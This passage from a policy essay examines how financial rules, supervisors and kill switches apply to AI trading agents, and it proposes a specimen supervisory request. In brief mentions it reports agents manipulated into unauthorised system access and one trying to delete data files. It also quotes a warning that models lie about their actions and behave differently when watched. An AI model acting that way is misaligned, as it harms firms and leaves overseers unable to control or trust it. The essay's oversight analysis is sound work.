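| EU rules on algorithmic trading, which the UK kept when it left the EU | In force since January 2018 | Firms must test and monitor algorithms and be able to cancel all their orders | Private investors who trade through a broker |
| US market access rule | Adopted in November 2010 | Brokers must block mistaken orders and orders above credit limits | Whether the strategy makes sense |
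| UK model-risk principles | Published in 2023 | Banks must validate and monitor their models | Hedge funds and independent brokers |
| UK senior managers regime | 2016 for banks, 2019 for most other firms | A named manager must take reasonable steps to prevent breaches | Harm that arises only between firms |

MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets, defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer decides details of an order, such as its timing, price or size, with little or no human intervention. An agent that trades alone fits this definition, but an assistant that only suggests trades for a person to enter by hand probably does not.

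A more detailed regulation, RTS 6, requires firms to test an algorithm before deploying or substantially updating it, and someone chosen by senior management must approve the release. The algorithm must not contribute to disorderly trading and must keep working in stressed markets. Once it is live, the firm's monitoring must raise alerts within five seconds, and the firm must have a kill switch that immediately cancels the firm's unexecuted orders.

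RTS 6 also requires a yearly stress test, but this mainly measures capacity. The firm runs its systems at twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. An agent could pass and still fail to recognise that an indebted fund is about to sell. But firms also have a broader duty to ensure their systems work in stressed markets, and MiFID II lets a supervisor demand details of a firm's strategies, limits and tests. A supervisor could therefore ask for a forced-selling test today, although the rules don't specify a pass mark.

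The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has a market access rule that applies to a broker's own orders and its customers', whatever produced them. Knight Capital, a US broker, broke the rule in August 2012 after installing new code on only seven of its eight servers. The eighth ran old code that sent millions of unintended orders in 45 minutes, and Knight lost more than $460 million. A language model could also send millions of unintended orders, and the rule's limits on orders would help to stop it.

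Other US rules have more gaps. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets, proposed testing rules for trading algorithms in 2015 but withdrew them in 2020 and placed duties on exchanges instead. In December 2024 its staff reminded firms that existing obligations apply when they use AI. In 2023 the SEC proposed rules on conflicts of interest when brokers and advisers use predictive technology, but it withdrew them in June 2025.

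FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, requires the people mainly responsible for designing or significantly changing a trading algorithm to register as securities traders. For an LLM agent, this may include whoever edits the prompt. In December 2025 FINRA warned that AI agents might act without human approval, exceed their authority and be hard to audit.

ESMA, the EU's markets authority, and IOSCO, the international association of securities regulators, have mostly applied old principles to AI. ESMA said in 2024 that a firm's management remains responsible for decisions whether people or AI tools make them, though its statement was about services to retail investors. IOSCO recommended in 2021 that firms test AI away from live markets, in both calm and stressed conditions, and added an AI Supervisory Toolkit in May 2026. IOSCO's guidance binds firms only if national regulators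 adopt it.

Banks face further checks on their models. Breeden (2026) explained in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* that the UK principles apply to any technology but deliberately include factors relevant to AI. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, discussed the principles with chief risk officers in October 2025. The topics included overfitting, in which a model performs well on its training data but badly on new data, and validation by people independent of the model's developers. The Bank intended to build on the principles during 2026.

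Under the senior managers regime, a firm cannot treat the agent as responsible. If the firm breaks a rule, the regulator can act against the manager in charge of that area, but only if it shows that the manager failed to take reasonable steps. Nobody has settled which steps are reasonable when a model's explanation of a trade may be wrong. A manager who set limits, read the test results and acted on failures would have a much better defence than one who relied on the agent's profits.

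### What the Financial Stability Board says about testing

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the world's largest economies. On 15 October 2026 it published the final version of 12 voluntary practices for firms that adopt AI. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) lists four that apply to the whole firm: strategy and oversight, accountability, AI risk management, and the ability to adapt. The other eight cover risk assessment, the choice of technology, data, explainability, performance, human oversight, cyber security and outside suppliers.

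Most of the testing advice in the FSB's June consultation draft is in the practice on performance. The FSB recommended judging an AI system's accuracy, the spread of its outputs, its robustness in new conditions, its stability when asked the same thing twice, and its response to extreme inputs. Firms should preferably set pass marks before they see any results. For agents, they should check whether the actions were appropriate as well as whether the agent reached its goal. The board called this an active area of research.

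In one of its case studies, a large international bank tested a new machine-learning model for its trading business, expecting it to outperform the older one. The new model did not consistently do so, including on stability, and its training data did not represent the data it would process in use, so the bank postponed it and kept the older model. A firm that had compared only each model's best backtest might have made the opposite choice.

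In another case, DIGIT reported, a large life insurer found during testing that people could manipulate its agents into trying to enter systems without permission. One agent tried to delete data files. An ordinary test of forecasting accuracy would not have found this behavior.

The draft also suggests giving each agent its own identifier, recording its intermediate steps and requiring two people to authorise large transactions. Firms should investigate when staff approve nearly everything an agent proposes, because the staff may have stopped checking. For performance tests, the FSB refers firms to existing guidance on models, including the UK principles and a 2026 document from the Federal Reserve and other US agencies.

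Firms can choose among these practices or ignore them all without breaking a rule. The law firm Skadden still expects the practices to influence supervisors, and in *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) it advises firms to compare their controls with them and keep a central inventory of their AI. If supervisors start asking for that inventory, the practices could matter a good deal without becoming binding.

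### Were the UK authorities waiting to see?

In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee accused the UK authorities of taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI in finance. It wanted the Bank of England and the FCA to run stress tests specific to AI, and the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud companies as critical third parties by the end of the year. Designation would let the financial authorities directly oversee the services those companies provide to the financial sector. The Committee also asked the FCA to explain how much assurance it expects from senior managers whose firms use AI.

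The Bank rejected the accusation in a letter dated 1 April. Breeden cited its model-risk principles, its survey of firms and a group of outside experts studying, among other things, how AI could speed up contagion between markets. The Bank was also analysing scenarios for AI investment and adoption, including their possible effects on the economy and core financial markets, and planned to reflect them in its wider stress tests. Separately, it was working on simulations of herding, a project now called Logos. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reported the reply when lawmakers published it two weeks later.

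The Bank was clearly doing more than waiting, but its reply only partly met the recommendation. A scenario with a crash in AI companies' shares tests whether banks can survive a loss, but not whether their trading agents would make the crash worse. The simulations address that question, but they use artificial portfolio managers, so they won't reveal a fault in a particular firm's agent.

Some of the disagreement was about timing. Hall had told the Committee in October 2025 that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets and that its job for now was to monitor, according to Commons, in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. If the Bank became concerned, it would usually speak first to the firms involved and then to regulators. This approach is reasonable while agents have little authority, but it depends on the Bank noticing problems in time, and Breeden acknowledged that the risks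 could grow quickly.

In April the Bank defended rules that treat all technologies alike, while keeping them under review. By the end of June its emphasis had moved. In her Sintra speech, Breeden said that these frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that more sophisticated governance might be needed. She thought it unrealistic to rely on a person to approve every action. The model behind the agents on Barton and colleagues' first platform produced so many replies that checking each one for a minute would have taken almost 6,000 hours a day, or about 744 people working eight-hour days.

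A human can be responsible for a model without approving each of its actions. Now Finance's *AI丨英央行官員:智能體興起或引發市場崩盤* reported that Breeden compared AI models to teenagers, who lie about what they have done and behave differently when someone is watching, and that regulators need a human to be responsible for the model. That person can set limits in advance and answer for the results without seeing each trade.

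In its latest judgement, in November, the Financial Policy Committee considered the use of agents in systemically important functions still limited and wanted safeguards to grow as firms give agents more authority and independence, Business Quarter reported. It also warned that agents could amplify stress even when each one works as intended. The Bank of England added that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control agents, individually and in groups.

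Linking safeguards to an agent's authority is sensible, and firms can do it without agreeing on when AI will become dangerous. But the authority of one agent is a poor measure of the risk from many. A thousand agents that can each sell £1 million can together sell as much as one agent with a limit of £1 billion.

### Would a market-wide kill switch work?

In the same speech, Breeden asked whether markets need guardrails, like circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She raised this as a question for research and did not propose a design. A person or program would have to trigger such a switch, based on evidence that AI was the cause.

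A firm is in the best position to stop its own agent because it can see the prompts, the replies and the orders. A sudden rise in rejected orders, for example, may reveal a fault within seconds. But the firm has a reason to hesitate if the agent is making money, and it can't see whether 50 other firms' agents are selling for the same reason as its own.

An exchange receives orders from many firms and can halt trading automatically. US share trading normally pauses for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7% or 13% from the previous day's close, and stops for the day at 20%. These pauses happened four times in March 2020. Triggering them requires no evidence about AI, so they are quick and hard to dispute. But they start only after a large fall, and they stop sensible trades along with bad ones.

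A supervisor could order all AI agents to stop while letting people trade, but this would be much harder. In the first few minutes, a model fault and a correct reaction to terrible news can both look like a wave of selling. Such faults should be rare, so most alarms would probably be false, as most early warnings are. The supervisor would also have to know which orders came from AI. EU and UK transaction reports identify the algorithm behind a trade with a code chosen by the firm, but the code doesn't show whether a language model was involved, or which one.

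Stopping the agents would also remove their buy orders. In the earlier example, selling £20 million of a share that trades £500 million a day lowered its price by 0.2%. If agents account for 60% of the volume and a switch removes them all, only £200 million is left, and the same sale lowers the price by about 0.32%. If the alarm also makes the remaining traders nervous and daily movements double, the fall is 0.63%, so the switch would have roughly tripled the cost of selling for someone who had nothing to do with the fault.

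A kill switch also leaves an agent's positions in place. If it stopped an agent that had bought shares and was halfway through selling futures to hedge them, the firm would still hold all the shares with only half the protection against a fall in price. Staff would have to finish the hedge by hand, perhaps while many other firms were trying to do the same.

Traders may also change their behaviour before a halt. On 4 January 2016 China introduced a rule that paused trading for 15 minutes when shares fell 5% and closed the market for the day when they fell 7%. The market closed early that day, and three days later it closed within half an hour of opening. Regulators suspended the rule that evening. Many observers thought that investors had hurried to sell before a halt prevented them from trading. An AI agent that knew the threshold could do the same much faster.

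The FSB draft describes a more gradual option in which a system moves in stages from autonomous to human operation. At the first stage, an agent might be able to reduce its positions but not add to them, with a cap on how fast it can sell. At the next stage, a person would approve each order. A separate rule for market makers could keep small quotes in place. Kohli's remedies suggest that slowing agents down may achieve much of what a full stop would.

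Firms also need a plan for restarting. If every agent resumes at the same time with the same news in its prompt, the selling may start again. It would help to stagger the restarts and to check that someone has found and removed the cause.

On this evidence, a market should have kill switches inside each firm and automatic trading halts based on price. A central switch for AI orders alone seems hard to justify until supervisors can identify those orders and have tested the switch in a simulated market that includes market makers.

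### Where the rules fall short

**Model providers.** A bank answers to its supervisor for what its AI agent does, but the company that trained the underlying model usually doesn't. The bank may be unable to inspect the model's training data or parameters. The UK Treasury can designate a provider as a critical third party, but it had designated none when Breeden wrote in April, well over a year after the authorities published their rules. The EU has a similar regime. Its first list, from November 2025, named 19 companies, including large cloud providers but no specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic.

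Designation would help less with trading mistakes than with outages. The UK regime aims to manage the damage when a provider's services fail or are disrupted. A model that stays online but gives every customer the same bad advice has not failed in the usual sense. The EU's AI Act puts duties on the developers of the most capable models, but those duties focus on dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control, and financial supervisors don't enforce them. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring but not trading.

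The EU's testing duties fall on investment firms, so a private investor who connects a chatbot to a brokerage account has no duty to test it. The broker's limits still apply, but to each account separately. If 100,000 customers' agents each sell $3,000 of the same share, every order easily passes those limits, even though the sales total $300 million. It is also unclear who pays when an agent misunderstands its owner. According to Business Quarter, the Financial Policy Committee listed accountability, liability and compensation among the unresolved questions and noted that some firms had restricted outside agents' access to customer accounts.

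A sensible first step would be for brokers to identify orders that arrive through an agent connection and add them up across customers. They could then slow these orders down when too many are on the same side. This would not stop an agent's owner from losing money on a bad strategy, but that risk also exists without AI.

RTS 6 requires new tests after a substantial update, but it was written for algorithms that the firm controls. A provider can change its language model while the firm's own code stays the same. The new version may trade very differently. In Ouyang and Sui's laboratory market, the two Llama models traded very differently from each other. A change to the prompt, the search tool or the news feed can also alter decisions.

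Firms could deal with this by keeping a fixed set of test cases and running them after every change. Suppose an agent got 84 of 100 simulated markets right before an update and 71 afterwards. If its true accuracy had not changed, a difference this large in either direction would occur about 3% of the time. The firm should treat the update as substantial even if the provider called it minor.

Each firm tests its own agent, and each supervisor mostly examines the firms it oversees. The FSB draft suggests testing how agents interact with each other, but a firm can do this only with agents it has access to, which rarely include its rivals'. In the earlier example, where 20 tested agents set off a forced sale, every firm's records would have met the requirements.

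### A specimen request to a firm

A supervisor could begin to close these gaps by sending the same request to every firm above a certain size. The example below lists evidence that a firm with good controls should already have.

| Subject | Request | What the supervisor checks |
|---|---|---|
| Models used | List every language model that affects prices or orders, including any that only score text. Give its provider, exact version, training cutoff and latest change. | Whether the version in use is the one the firm tested |
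| Authority granted | For each agent, state the largest order, position and daily sale it can make, whether it can borrow, and which actions need approval. Name the senior manager responsible and the people who can stop it. | Whether software outside the model enforces the limits, and whether someone can stop the agent at any hour |
| Test records | Send every test from the past year, including failures, with the pass marks and the dates on which the firm set them. | Whether the tests cover new conditions, and how many versions the firm tried before one passed |
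| Decision logs | For 50 orders that the supervisor selects, send the full prompt, the reply, the results of any searches, the control checks and the final order. | Whether the stated reasons fit the inputs, and whether staff ever reject a proposal |
| Shared providers | Name the companies that supply the models, cloud services, news and market data. Explain what happens if each is unavailable, or wrong, for a day. | Which dependencies many firms share, and whether the backup uses the same model |

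The supervisor should choose the 50 orders itself, because a firm would pick its best ones. It should include some from volatile days and some that led to large losses. It should also ask for a few occasions when the agent considered trading but did nothing, since a market maker that stops quoting leaves no order to inspect.

Test results can then determine how much authority an agent gets. For example, a firm might let an agent that has passed only a backtest make recommendations. After a blind run and tests with close variants, the agent could place orders of up to £100,000 with a person's approval. Once it had also passed the forced-selling test and three months of trading with its orders disconnected from the exchange, it could trade up to £1 million without approval. If an update reduced its score below the pass mark, it would go back a stage. The amounts are arbitrary, but a rule like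 this would turn the Financial Policy Committee's principle into something a supervisor can check.

The replies become more useful when the supervisor combines them. Suppose 40 firms reply, and 16 of them use models from provider A, 14 from B and 10 from C. If the agents using A can sell £9 billion a day, those using B £2 billion and those using C £1 billion, then A supplies 40% of the firms, but its models control 75% of the total selling authority. A count of firms alone would understate how much of the potential selling depends on A.

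The supervisor could also send all 40 firms the same 50 scenarios and ask what their agents would do. Suppose 34 would sell gilts after a jump in yields, and their daily limits add up to £3 billion in a market that trades £12 billion a day. By the square-root rule, selling that much over a day would move the price by about half its typical daily movement. If all the orders arrived within a few minutes, the effect could be much larger. The supervisor could then ask some firms to change their limits or timing, since no firm would have known to do so from its own results.

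This approach has weaknesses. Firms may tune their agents to the scenarios, so the supervisor would have to change the scenarios each time. The supervisor would also have to protect the replies carefully, because they would reveal valuable strategies. Private investors and foreign funds would mostly be missing. The supervisor would need staff who can tell a good test from an impressive document and who have time to read the replies, since unread replies would only add paperwork.

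### The case for rules that treat all technologies alike

Industry groups want supervisors to go no further than broad principles. The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026) asked the FSB to keep its practices proportionate and technology-neutral, and to prevent them and the case studies from becoming prescriptive requirements. It also welcomed the FSB's recognition that failing to adopt AI can itself create risks. GFMA's members would bear the cost of stricter rules, but its argument should still be judged on its merits.

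A technology-neutral rule such as a price collar stops a bad order whether it comes from a language model, an older algorithm or a human trader, and it doesn't become outdated when the technology changes. A rule aimed at language models would encourage firms to argue about which systems it covers, especially when an LLM supplies only one input to a larger system. It could also miss automatic selling rules like those in Kohli's simulations, which need no AI.

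Many firms also seem able to work with the current approach. Breeden recalled that when the Bank and the FCA asked in 2022 whether regulation prevented safe use of AI, many respondents said it did not. But some wanted guidance that could keep up with the technology, and many were concerned about their growing reliance on outside models and data. Firms that support neutral rules may still need to know how those rules apply to a model that its provider can change overnight.

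The best compromise is probably to keep the legal duties technology-neutral and make the supervisor's questions specific. A duty to test trading systems in stressed conditions, for example, can apply to every firm. If a firm uses a language model, the supervisor would also ask about memorised outcomes, planted instructions, changed prompts and shared providers, because older algorithms rarely have these problems. The supervisor can revise its questions in weeks, while changing the law may take years.

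The cost depends mostly on staff time. A firm with 20 agents that each change once a month would run 240 rounds of tests a year. At two working days each, that is 480 days, the work of a little more than two full-time employees. A large bank could easily absorb this, but a ten-person fund might give up on AI or, worse, describe its agent as something else to avoid the tests. Whether a firm faces the full request should therefore depend on how much its agents can trade. A small fund whose agent can sell only £100,000 a day could send just the list of models and limits and keep the rest on file.
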